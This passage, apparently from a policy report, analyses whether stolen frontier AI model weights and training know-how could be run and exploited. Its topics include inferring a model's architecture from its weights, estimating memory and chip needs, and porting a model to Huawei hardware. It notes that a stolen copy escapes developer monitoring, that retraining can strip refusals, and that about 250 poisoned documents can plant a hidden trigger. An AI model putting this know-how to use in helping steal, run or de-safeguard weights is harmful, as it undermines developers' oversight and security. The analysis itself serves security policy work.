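Completeness is the hardest condition to judge beforehand. Claude Code was a complete program, but customers paid for the program together with a model. Yandex's code needed a whole company to make it useful. AMSC's software also depended on much that was not in the file, and the theft worked because Sinovel had already bought or built nearly all of it. Completeness depends on what the thief already has, which is also why a thief with a full set of aircraft drawings can still have most of the work left to do.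 Someone trying to predict whether a theft of code or model weights will work should ask what else the owner needs to make the stolen thing useful.

Quick use also doesn't make a theft valuable. The text-comparison routine that Huawei copied met all three conditions but was worth almost nothing, because Huawei already had others. The stolen code was worth more to Sinovel, which would otherwise have had to keep paying AMSC. But Sinovel's six-year contract with Karabasevic suggests that it did not expect the copy he made on March 7 to be enough for long.

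## What does a thief need to run a stolen frontier model?

A thief who has a frontier model's weights needs fewer other things to run the model than Sinovel needed to use AMSC's turbine code. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organization RAND, lists only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, as prerequisites.

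RAND interviewed 32 experts and chose to concentrate on weights because they are the product of the computing power, data and methods that make training expensive. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights can skip training. RAND estimated the computing cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. It also thought weights were easier to protect than training data, which often comes from public sources, or the architecture, which many employees have to know.

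Frontier models have become larger and more complicated since 2024. RAND's list also omits some smaller necessities, presumably because it took them for granted.

### The parts of a runnable model

A weights file contains large tables of numbers. To use them, a computer needs a description of the model's architecture, which specifies how many layers of tables there are and what to do with each. Developers of open-weight models usually put the main facts in a short settings file and the detailed steps in the inference software.

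The computer also needs a tokenizer, which converts text into numbers for the model and converts the model's output back into text. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, each with its own number. A tokenizer is a small file that developers usually keep with the weights, and OpenAI has published several of its own. A thief without the tokenizer would see the model's replies only as numbers, but a codebreaker could probably decipher them, because common words and punctuation marks would stand out by how often they appeared.

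Inference software loads the weights, divides the work among the accelerators and handles users' requests. Anyone can download vLLM or SGLang, two free programs that run most open-weight models. But leading labs write much of their own inference software, and if a lab's model has an unusual architecture, the free programs won't run it until somebody adapts them.

RAND notes that a thief might infer the architecture from the weights. Moonshot's description of K3, on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, suggests how much a thief could learn this way. A table with about 160,000 rows and 7,168 columns is almost certainly the list of tokens, so its shape reveals the size of the vocabulary and the width of the model. Someone who counted the other tables would find 93 layers, nearly all of them containing 896 blocks called experts. But the tables would not reveal that K3 uses only 16 of those experts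 for each token, because they would look the same if it used 8 or 32. They also do not record the uncommon formula that K3 applies between multiplications.

A thief could try likely values and keep whichever made the model best at predicting ordinary text. This gets harder if the lab has made several unusual choices, because one wrong guess can make the output gibberish and hide that the other guesses were right. The thief doesn't need to guess if they also have the lab's inference code or have hired someone who remembers the design.

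### Memory

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models. Suppose that a stolen model has a trillion parameters, which is another name for weights. The memory they take up is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 8 bits per parameter, the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes (GB), so 13 accelerators with 80 GB each can hold them. Engineers can reduce the memory needed by storing each weight less precisely, a technique called quantization. At 4 bits, the weights fill 500 GB and fit on 7 accelerators, usually with a small loss of quality.

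In practice, running a model takes more accelerators than are needed just to hold its weights, because it also requires working memory. This memory mainly stores intermediate results about the text so far, which the accelerators would otherwise have to recalculate for every new token. The amount needed grows with the length of each conversation and the number of users. Servers also tend to come with eight accelerators, so engineers round up to a whole number of servers.

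Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 models have about a trillion parameters, so they can be used to check these estimates. At 8 bits, the smallest practical set-up is 16 accelerators rather than the estimated 13, according to vLLM's *Kimi-K2-Instruct* guide. The 4-bit version of Kimi K2.6 takes up about 594 GB, according to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*. This is more than the estimated 500 GB because Moonshot left some weights at higher precision. The model needs about 640 GB when running, which would use all the memory of eight 80 GB accelerators but fits comfortably on one server with eight Nvidia H200s, which have 141 GB each.

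The best closed models may well be larger than a trillion parameters. K3 has 2.8 trillion, and NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* instructions call for 32 H200s or 16 of the newer GB200s to run one copy. A model with ten trillion parameters at 4 bits would need at least 63 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each. Most hobbyists and small criminal groups couldn't get that many, but a government or a large technology company easily could, and may already have tens of thousands.

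### Computing power

Each token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter the model uses. A mixture-of-experts model such as K3 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, because a small component called a router picks a few experts. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion at a time (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025, *Kimi K2*). A token therefore takes about 64 billion operations, against 2 trillion if the model used every parameter. The design doesn't reduce the memory needed, since the next token may use different experts.

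An H200 can perform roughly a quadrillion operations a second, enough in theory to generate more than 15,000 of K2's tokens. A single user would get far fewer, because the accelerator has to read the active weights from memory for each new token. At 8 bits per weight, the active weights take up 32 GB, and an H200 can read 4,800 GB a second, so it could generate at most 150 tokens a second. Several accelerators can generate tokens faster by each reading part of the weights.

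A busy service gets around this by handling many users together, so that each weight it fetches serves several conversations. A mixture-of-experts model needs very many users for this to work, because their tokens go to different experts. That is one reason the K2 deployment described in LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) used 128 H200s. A thief who wanted only a few conversations at a time could manage with 8 or 16 accelerators, but would pay much more per token than the owner does.

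Even inefficient inference takes little computation compared with training. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token: two to make the prediction, which is all that inference requires, and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. With that much computation, a thief could generate about 46 trillion tokens, or 46 billion answers of a thousand tokens each. This comparison leaves out K2's later stages of training and any failed experiments, so it understates how much computation the thief would save.

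### Two leaked models

Outsiders have run leaked models, though nobody is known to have stolen and run a leading lab's best one. In February 2023 Meta offered a family of models called LLaMA to researchers who accepted its terms, and within days somebody was sharing the weights publicly. *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (Willison, 2023) describes how people then got the models running on ordinary hardware. On March 10 Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program for running them on a MacBook. It stored the weights at 4 bits, which shrank the 7-billion-parameter version to 4 GB and the 13-billion one to just under 8 GB. Willison had the smaller version working on a laptop that night and the larger one the next morning. On March 12 somebody reported running the smaller one on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card, at ten seconds per token.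 By March 13 it was also running on a phone, but even more slowly.

Hobbyists got the leaked weights running on a laptop in about a week. But Meta had published a paper about the models and code for running them, so Gerganov did not have to guess the architecture. The models were also small. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests, but GPT-3 dated from 2020.

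The second leak began around January 28, 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b online. Within days, people had tested it and found that it came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark, according to VentureBeat. Somebody had also converted the quantized weights back to a higher-precision format, though that could not restore the detail lost in quantization. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, then confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an old Mistral model.

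This model was easy to run because Mistral had made it by retraining Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model that common software already supported. RAND says that at least one of the two leaked models, and arguably both, ranked among the most capable of the time. That is generous, since OpenAI had better models on both occasions. The leaks show how quickly people can run weights that fit existing software, but a frontier lab's weights might not fit it.

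### Running an unfamiliar model

Kimi K3 is a harder test. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), its design departs from convention almost everywhere that inference software relies on it. In 69 of its 93 layers, for instance, the software overwrites its record of earlier text as it goes, instead of adding to it as usual, so it has to manage two kinds of working memory.

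SGLang and vLLM could both run K3 on July 27, 2026, the day Moonshot released the weights. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports a speed of 118 tokens a second per user on 16 of Nvidia's GB300s, and 370 with the addition of a smaller model that predicts the next few tokens for K3 to check. An outside company, Inferact, trained and published that smaller model, so a thief who failed to get a lab's own version could probably train a substitute.

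But the programmers had started before July 27. Moonshot had announced K3 about two weeks earlier, and on July 22 vLLM (2026) reported that its developers were finishing the work with Moonshot, Nvidia and AMD. *Kimi K3 is here. Try it now*, by Baseten, a hosting company that tried early versions of both programs, calls adding a model to inference software "non-trivial". A thief would have to do this without help from the model's developer.

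Once somebody has adapted the software, others can use it almost immediately. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how a company with no partnership or advance briefing served K3 on the first day from the public download. It credits the SGLang and vLLM teams, who had done the difficult part.

Loading the weights can still go wrong. One user wrote on Hugging Face that an early version of vLLM put about 130 GB of K3's weights on each of 16 H200s instead of the expected 98 GB. Doubling the number of accelerators hardly helped. SGLang loaded the same files at about 103 GB each, which showed that the files were sound and the fault lay in vLLM. A thief with only one program could not make this comparison and, having guessed parts of the architecture, might not know whether to blame the files, the guesses or the software. Collins's British physicists had the same problem with a laser that looked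 exactly like a working one.

Developers also write instructions for people who download open-weight models. Moonshot released K3 with a detailed technical report and three tools from its training system, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). The K3 page explains that users must send the model's earlier reasoning back with each new message, because Moonshot trained it that way. Someone who did not know this could get worse answers from a perfect copy of the model without ever seeing an error message. A lab has such instructions somewhere, but it may not store them with the weights.

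Good documentation saves time, but skilled users can manage without much of it. Willison recounts in *Mixtral of experts* that in December 2023 Mistral posted a link to its Mixtral model with no explanation and published a full description three days later. Programmers had the model running before the description appeared, though the download included the tokenizer and the main settings.

A skilled team might need weeks or a few months to get a stolen frontier model running if it has an unusual design and comes without instructions. This is an extrapolation from cases in which the developer wanted other people to be able to run the model.

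### Moving a model to Huawei chips

American export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's best accelerators to China, so a Chinese thief might want to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead. The weights can stay the same, because multiplying two numbers gives the same result on any chip, apart from rounding, but engineers have to rewrite the low-level code that controls how the chip does the multiplications and moves numbers in and out of memory. According to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, developers for years tuned inference software to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and makers of Chinese chips then had to spend a long time adapting it.

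New models now run on other companies' chips sooner after they run on Nvidia's. The market research firm TrendForce reports that the delay was typically months, but that V4, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, ran on chips from Huawei and several other Chinese makers when it came out in April 2026. Huawei had worked closely with DeepSeek before the release, according to the South China Morning Post. DeepSeek still expected limited capacity until the second half of the year, when Huawei's new Ascend 950 was due.

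In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, and published the inference code. Over a two-hour period, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens a second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, but DeepSeek had already processed 97.2% of the input and kept the intermediate results, according to *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报). Those stored results are much of the reason the wait was short. DeepSeek also chose which two hours to report, but the figures come from a service with real customers, so they are better evidence than a laboratory demonstration.

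A thief could borrow from the published code, but it is not the whole system. Zhong Xinlong, a Chinese industry researcher interviewed by the newspaper, said that DeepSeek had not released everything a complete online service needs, such as the part that balances the load between copies of the model. He also said that just porting code to a chip makes poor use of the chip. DeepSeek's engineers also knew their own model thoroughly, and a stolen American model would be less familiar to the people trying to run it. If the American lab had written its software for Google's or Amazon's chips, as Google and Anthropic do with some of their software, the stolen low-level code would be of little use on an Ascend.

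Running a model slowly is much easier than running it well. Even Huawei's older Ascend 910C achieved roughly 60% of the inference performance of Nvidia's H100 in earlier DeepSeek tests, according to Tom's Hardware. vLLM's public *DeepSeek V4 Flash* guide explains how to run that model on one Huawei server with eight accelerators of either 64 or 128 GB. The larger server's 1,024 GB would just fit a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, but would leave only 24 GB for working memory, so in practice a thief would want two servers. A thief who needs to run just one copy can also avoid switching to Huawei chips, since Chinese companies already have far more Nvidia accelerators than one copy requires. Whether China could serve a stolen model to millions of people depends on its total computing capacity.

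### Tools around the model

A commercial AI product also includes software that lets the model search the web, run programs and edit files. These tools raised K3's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, from 43.5% to 56.0%, according to Moonshot.

Who made the tools seems to matter less. Moonshot's figures show hardly any advantage from running K3 with the company's own coding program, Kimi Code, though Moonshot says K3 works best with it. K3 scored 67.5 on one coding benchmark with Kimi Code and 67.3 with a simpler program from outside the company. On Moonshot's own benchmark, it scored 72.9 with Kimi Code and 73.7 with Anthropic's Claude Code. These are only two tests of one model, and a lab could train a model to depend more on private tools. But a thief could start with the coding programs that OpenAI and Google have published, and should lose little performance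 by doing so.

Some of what the thief lacks would have been a hindrance. When Moonshot tested Claude Fable 5 on its own coding benchmark, Anthropic's safeguards passed the work to a weaker model in 13 of 80 tasks. Anthropic's service does this switching, so a stolen copy of the weights would not. The copy would still refuse some requests, because developers also train models to refuse, but Anthropic could not monitor the thief's requests or cut off access.

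### Encryption and special hardware

A lab might also tie its model to particular hardware, even if only by accident. Baseten says it often converts new models to a 4-bit number format designed for Nvidia's latest chips. It did not have to convert K3, because Moonshot had trained the model to work in a more widely supported format. A thief would have to convert weights stored in a rare format, and the converted weights would take up more memory or be less accurate, but they would still run.

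Encryption is a much bigger obstacle, because a thief who copies an encrypted file without the key cannot use it. RAND recommends confidential computing, in which the weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware that is using them. It also suggests developing devices that would hold the weights and output only the model's answers, though it warns that its most advanced measures might take around five years.

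Encryption differs from the obstacles that the skeptics had in mind. A thief can gradually work out an unfamiliar architecture, and an experienced team will do it faster than a beginner. But experience with AI will not help it guess a modern encryption key, and once it has the key, encryption is no longer an obstacle. One unencrypted copy on a research system would also undo the protection. In 2024 RAND listed confidential computing among the urgent measures that frontier labs had not yet fully put in place.

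## How much would a stolen model help, and for how long?

Once a stolen model is running, its value depends on what the thief uses it for. A few copies could be enough to help a team of hackers, but helping a whole workforce could take hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which the thief can't copy over a network. In either case, the stolen model's advantage shrinks as the thief's own models improve.

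### A few valuable uses

The best evidence about small-scale use comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, and had OpenAI's models attack it without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest run cost about $50.

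At that speed, a small cluster running four attacks at once would finish about six a day, or nearly 200 a month. Each attack would probably cost the thief more than $168 on such a small cluster, but even at ten times that price, a month of attacks would cost about $300,000.

Real targets may be harder, because the simulated network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. A stolen model would let China's skilled hackers attack more places at once, but it might not get them into many places they could not already reach, since they have been breaking into American networks for more than twenty years.

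Still, a lead of a few months can matter a lot in hacking. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same network. A thief whose own models were at that level would go from never succeeding to nearly always succeeding, at least on networks like this one. Access gained with the stolen model can also outlast its advantage, since hackers who get into a network can leave a hidden way back in. But the owner can also use the model to find and fix weaknesses, and will have had it for longer than the thief.

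### Serving a whole country

A model's economic value depends heavily on how many people can use it and how much they can use it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but argued that America would keep an advantage in total computing capacity, and that this would do more to transform its economy.

Some rough arithmetic shows how much capacity mass use might take. If an accelerator in a busy service generates 2,000 tokens a second, it produces about 170 million a day. A chatbot that gives 100 million people 10,000 tokens each a day would then need about 6,000 accelerators, and perhaps two or three times as many to cope with busy hours. China could manage that. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao already has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*.

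Agents, which are models that work through long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens. If each of the same 100 million people had an agent that generated a million tokens a day, the service would need about 580,000 accelerators.

Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. This makes it one of the largest AI data centers in China, though they think two others may match or slightly exceed it. It has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye, who write for the research group Epoch AI, worked out Horinger's power capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips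 it holds.

China and the United States are much closer in total data center capacity than in the size of a single site. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 gigawatts of data centers in China, against 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026. But many data centers do not hold AI chips, and Chinese AI chips do less computing with the same electricity. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

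Chips are also scarce within China. Huawei put off selling its AI systems abroad because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Running a stolen model therefore takes accelerators away from some other use, probably running a Chinese model. If the stolen model gives somewhat better answers but needs three times as much computation for each, China gets a third as many answers from the same chips. For everyday work, that could leave it worse off than if it had stolen nothing.

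Mass use would also make the theft hard to hide. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short informal post, suggests that a developer could train its model to react to a secret passphrase, then try the phrase on any service it suspected of running the stolen model. Banerjee also doubts that a thief could make money by selling access to the public, because the victim could release its best model and undercut the thief's prices. This argument is persuasive for Russia, Banerjee's example, which has few chips, but less so for China, where a thief would face little American competition at home because American labs block Chinese customers and China blocks American services.

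### What an owner can do that a customer cannot

Someone who can pay to use a model may still gain by stealing it, because customers use it on the developer's terms. The developer can monitor requests, block dangerous ones, ban users and withdraw the model altogether. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that these measures depend on controlling access to the model, so they fail once other people have the weights.

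An AI developer can watch how customers use its models. The political scientists and officials who worried about Chinese hacking in 2015 had no equivalent, since the owner of a stolen aircraft design could not watch the thief use it. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn 2026) describes a Chinese attacker who linked about twenty AI models together to attack real victims. Americans know about the attacks because the attacker used Anthropic's models and Anthropic reported what it saw. Anthropic would not have seen the same attacks if the attacker had run a stolen copy.

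Someone who has the weights can also retrain the model. A Chinese weapons laboratory would be unlikely to send its secret files to an American company, but it could train a stolen copy on them on site. According to AISI, retraining can also stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and this is often easy to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore treats a stolen closed model as carrying risks similar to those of an open-weight model, but potentially without any of the mitigations.

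However, an open-weight model offers the same freedom legally. A laboratory that already runs Kimi K3 on its own computers can retrain it on secret files without anyone watching. If it stole a better model, it would gain only the difference in ability between the two, and that difference shrinks as open-weight models improve.

### How long the advantage lasts

How quickly the benefit of a stolen model shrinks depends mostly on how far the thief is behind the victim. The illustrative calculations below measure a model by the date the victim reached its level. They assume at first that the victim and the thief each make one month's worth of progress every month.

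Call the thief's lag G months. If it steals the victim's best model today, its own models will reach the same level in G months. After t months, the stolen model is still ahead of the thief's own by

remaining advantage = G − t

Lohn estimates that Chinese models are about six months behind the leading American ones. A stolen model would therefore start about six months ahead of the thief's own, but that lead would shrink to nothing over the next six months as the thief's models improved. By then the victim would have made another six months of progress, so the thief would be as far behind as it would have been without the theft.

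A thief that needs two months to get the model running loses more than half of the benefit, even though the delay takes up only a third of the six-month period. It has four months of advantage left, and it has missed the months in which the stolen model was furthest ahead. Adding up the remaining advantage over time gives ½ × 6 × 6 = 18 for a thief that can use the model at once, and ½ × 4 × 4 = 8 for one that needs two months.

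By the same calculation, a thief twelve months behind with no delay gets 72, four times as much as one six months behind. The most backward East German industries gained the least from stolen technology, but a finished model requires less absorptive capacity than a chip design. Stealing weights may therefore help some laggards that would gain little from other kinds of theft, if they have the chips.

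The two sides may also progress at different speeds. If the thief progresses at three quarters of the other side's speed, its own models take eight months instead of six to reach the stolen model's level.

### Unreleased models and faster research

Most published estimates of the lag compare models that outsiders can test. Developers also have models they have not released. OpenAI said of Astra, while it was still an "upcoming model", that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability, the highest in the company's safety framework. If a lab's best internal model is U months ahead of its best public one, a thief that takes the internal model gains

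advantage at the time of theft = G + U

If the thief is six months behind the best released model and the lab's internal model is four months ahead of it, stealing the internal model gains the thief ten months. The Cipher Brief article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues for this reason that internal models are the ones most worth protecting. Outsiders seldom know the size of the internal model's lead, U. It can also change quickly, because a lab that fears what its model could do may hold it back for months and then release it once the safeguards are ready.

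The simple calculation breaks down if the stolen model speeds up the thief's own research. Suppose that the thief's models improve s times as fast until they catch up with the stolen one. They then catch up after

time to catch up = G ÷ s

If a thief is six months behind and the stolen model makes its research 1.5 times as fast, its own models catch up with the stolen one in four months instead of six. The stolen model becomes obsolete two months earlier only because the thief has made two extra months of progress, which it keeps after it stops using the stolen model.

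Banerjee imagines an internal model that makes AI research five times as fast. The thief's own models would then catch up in little more than a month, and the thief would keep nearly five months of progress. But the victim would also be using such a model. If the victim's research ran five times as fast and the thief's did not, a six-month gap would grow to eighteen months after three months, measured at the old speed of progress. Avoiding that could be worth more to the thief than closing the original gap.

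Researchers also need accelerators to test their ideas. A thief with a tenth of the victim's accelerators could run fewer copies of the model and fewer of the experiments those copies proposed, so its research would probably speed up less. *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, an early 2025 post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, predicts that China will probably steal early models that can greatly speed up AI research. Greenblatt expects the remaining differences between the two countries to come mostly from computing power, and concludes that export controls should cover chips for inference as well as for training. That conclusion would hold even if the models are less useful for research than Greenblatt expects, because hacking and mass use also depend on inference.

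### Having a model and making the next one

Banerjee points out that weights reveal little about how the developer made the model, so a thief can have the best model in the world and still not know how to make another. Collins's laboratory was in the same position with the laser it bought.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers how labs with less computing power might compete with labs that have more. They can copy the larger labs' innovations or train on their models' outputs, but this mainly helps them catch up. To overtake the larger labs, they have to improve their own methods faster. Catching up can still make it easier to overtake later, so a stolen model may give lasting help to a lab that already has good ideas of its own.

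The thief can also try to improve the stolen model itself. A capable lab can build on weights that somebody else trained, as Mistral did with Llama 2. This lengthens the advantage. If the thief can add a share f of its later progress to the stolen model, its own models catch up after

time to catch up = G ÷ (1 − f)

If f is zero, the thief cannot improve the stolen model at all, and a six-month lag again means the model helps for six months. If the thief can add half of its own progress to the stolen model, the model helps for twelve months. If it could add all of its progress, its own models would never catch up, and the theft would permanently move it forward by six months.

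Nobody has published an estimate of f for a frontier model. At first, f is probably well above zero, because developers teach models a good deal in the later stages of training, and a thief could add some later-stage training of its own. It should then fall, since using a better architecture or better basic training data usually means training a new model from scratch, which the thief has to do with its own chips and know-how.

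### Would China want a stolen model?

All this assumes somebody wants the weights. Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the USCC in April 2026 that China's incentives to steal American AI were "mixed". Lohn thinks American companies are racing to build the most capable systems regardless of cost, while China is trying to reach as many users as possible with free models that are good enough for most purposes. Even large American companies use Chinese models, because they can run them on their own servers. A country competing this way gains less from a slightly better model, especially one that costs more to run.

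A stolen model would also fit badly into the strategy of giving models away. If China released one openly, the victim would probably recognize it, and Banerjee thinks the diplomatic damage would deter most governments. Beijing's commitment to openness also has limits. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for AI to be secure and controllable (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

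Distrust is another reason for China to hold back. China's leaders know that a model can carry its developer's view of the world. They may also fear a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave when a particular phrase or situation comes up. Lohn cites American research in which 250 documents in the training data were enough to plant one. China already keeps out American AI services, and had apparently not bought the American chips that Washington had recently allowed it to have. According to Lohn, its policy has been to favor domestic suppliers even when this causes shortages.

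The distrust matters more for some uses than others. A ministry that relied on a stolen American model for years would risk hidden triggers that it could not find by inspecting the weights. A hacking team has less to fear, because it can check whether each break-in worked. A government that dislikes depending on foreign suppliers may prefer a stolen copy to a subscription, because the supplier cannot switch off the copy. The Cipher Brief notes that the Chinese military already uses American open-weight models, so distrust has not stopped it so far.

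Lohn told the commission that China's reasons to steal had been limited until recently but were growing, mainly because the best models had begun to provide a tactical advantage in cybersecurity. Anthropic was not selling its Mythos model to the public, so if China wanted to know what the model could do, "they have to steal it". Even a government with no plans to attack anyone could use a stolen copy to find out which of its own systems the model could break into. Lohn added that AI companies hold lists of thousands of newly found software vulnerabilities. A thief could use such a list without the model, though the list would lose value as companies fixed the flaws.

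Others think a stolen model would help far more. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that adversaries who steal weights "could erase potentially years of technological advantage". But in June 2026 the former White House AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), and a theft cannot erase years from a lead that short. It could keep the lead from growing to years if the stolen model speeds up research and the thief has enough chips to use it. The warning is more plausible for a future internal model than for the models on sale in 2026.

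Chinese companies clearly want the capabilities of American models. In September 2026 the NSA and two other American agencies said that these companies were training their own models on the outputs of American ones (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). This is easier and less risky than stealing weights, so it does not show that the companies would steal weights too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

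A lack of known thefts is weak evidence about what China wants, because a successful thief would try to hide the theft. A government might also be waiting for a more useful model to steal. Banerjee points out that the labs would tighten their security after discovering a theft, so an attacker might get only one chance. If so, a government would have reason to save that chance for an internal model that could speed up its research, rather than use it on a model that its own labs would match in six months.

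## Can algorithmic insights and training know-how be stolen in usable form?

A stolen model goes out of date within months, but a lab's knowledge of training can help a thief build every later model. Some of this knowledge can be stated in a sentence, while some is judgment that the people who have it may be unable to explain.

### Layers of know-how

A short idea is the easiest thing to steal. One of the best known is a rule for using additional computing power, which a lab can put toward a larger model, more training text, or both. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of any increase into model size. By their rule, a lab with 100 times the computation would make its model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 models and found that size and text should grow equally, so the same lab would increase each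 tenfold. DeepMind published this rule, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model that demonstrated it. If DeepMind had kept it secret, anyone who overheard it could have used it without training the 400 models.

Training code is easy to copy but harder to run elsewhere, because a lab usually writes it for its own chips, storage and network. Code can be written to run on different makers' chips. *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), Argonne National Laboratory's course for users of its supercomputers, teaches a set of programs that avoid Nvidia-specific commands for this reason. A company that trains on only one kind of chip has little reason to do this, and a thief with another kind would have to adapt the code without help.

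Training data can be too large to steal easily. Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion tokens would fill about 60 terabytes at four bytes each, while its weights take up about one terabyte. But much of a lab's text comes from the public web, so a thief may need only the method for selecting it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, mention a study that claimed a tenfold gain in training efficiency from its dataset, DCLM. Much of that gain came from a small program that scores web pages by how closely they resemble good answers to questions. With such a program and a copy of the web, a thief could rebuild most of the dataset. But the thief would have to copy all the text that a lab has bought or paid experts to write.

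The settings for a training run include the step size, which usually changes during training according to a schedule, and the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment. They might fit on a page or two, but a reader could not tell from the list which ones matter or how to change them for a different model. Even experts can misjudge this. Researchers long believed that SGD, the simplest training method, was inherently worse for language models than the more elaborate Adam. According to Gundlach and colleagues, SGD nearly matched Adam in a 2025 study once it was given the right settings. Collins's laser builders had made a similar mistake about inductance.

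Records of failed experiments can save a thief a lot of computing. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* mentions that experiments sometimes use ten times the resources of training the final model. If the final run uses one unit of computing and the experiments use ten, a thief who can skip half the experiments needs 6 units instead of 11. The records are less useful the more the thief's model differs from the victim's, since a method that failed in one design may work in another.

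Judgment about what to try next, which researchers call taste, is the hardest layer to copy. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring taste in language models, defines it as "the set of intuitions and good judgment guiding a researcher's decisions" where there is no obvious way to find the right answer. For example, when a trick helps in a small model, someone has to decide whether to risk a month-long training run on it. The lab's files may record the decision but not how that person reached it, so a rival who wants this ability may have to hire the person.

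### Do ideas travel easily?

An engineer who changes jobs can carry a short idea in their head, where no security software will detect it. Other ideas reach rivals through published papers. Sometimes rivals only need to know that something can be done, as when DeepSeek produced a reasoning model within months of OpenAI's first, although OpenAI had kept its method secret. A government can also encourage people to move. Lohn told the USCC that China had used coercion as well as rewards, such as its Thousand Talents recruitment program, to bring AI researchers to the country. Lohn also said that American policies had helped China by driving away foreign researchers.

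A good idea also keeps its value longer than a stolen model does. If a secret method halves the computation that training requires, a thief with 10,000 accelerators can train every model as if it had 20,000, until the point when it would have found the method anyway. But an idea that spreads easily may not be worth stealing. If papers and new recruits would have brought it to the thief six months later, the thief gets it only six months sooner by stealing it.

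One reason to doubt that stolen methods would be usable is that a method is tied to particular hardware and software. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper on whether developers with small budgets can catch up with the leaders, notes that some innovations may never spread because they are specific to one firm's combination of models, hardware and agent software. For example, a technique that speeds up training by exploiting how Google connects its chips may not help on a cluster of Huawei chips.

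The gains from different improvements also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much computation each of several well-known improvements saved on its own. Multiplying those savings together suggested that a model with all of the improvements would need 21.7 times less computation than the old design they used for comparison, but when they combined the improvements, the reduction was only 7.9 times. A thief that already has its own solution to a problem will therefore gain less from the victim's solution than the victim did. A competent Chinese rival that stole ten secret improvements from an American lab might benefit from only two or three, and it would have to test them to find out which.

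### Do the gains need large-scale computing?

Some methods may be useful only to a lab with a great deal of computing power. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared hundreds of past language models and estimated that better methods reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Their main statistical model treated these gains as the same for large and small training runs, because letting them differ barely changed how well it fitted the data.

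Gundlach and colleagues tested this with experiments. They describe the gain from a new method with a function f, such that

new method using C ÷ f(C) = old method using C

where C is an amount of computation and the equals sign means equal performance. If f is 10 everywhere, every lab needs a tenth of the computation it needed before. If f grows with C, the labs with the most computing power gain the most.
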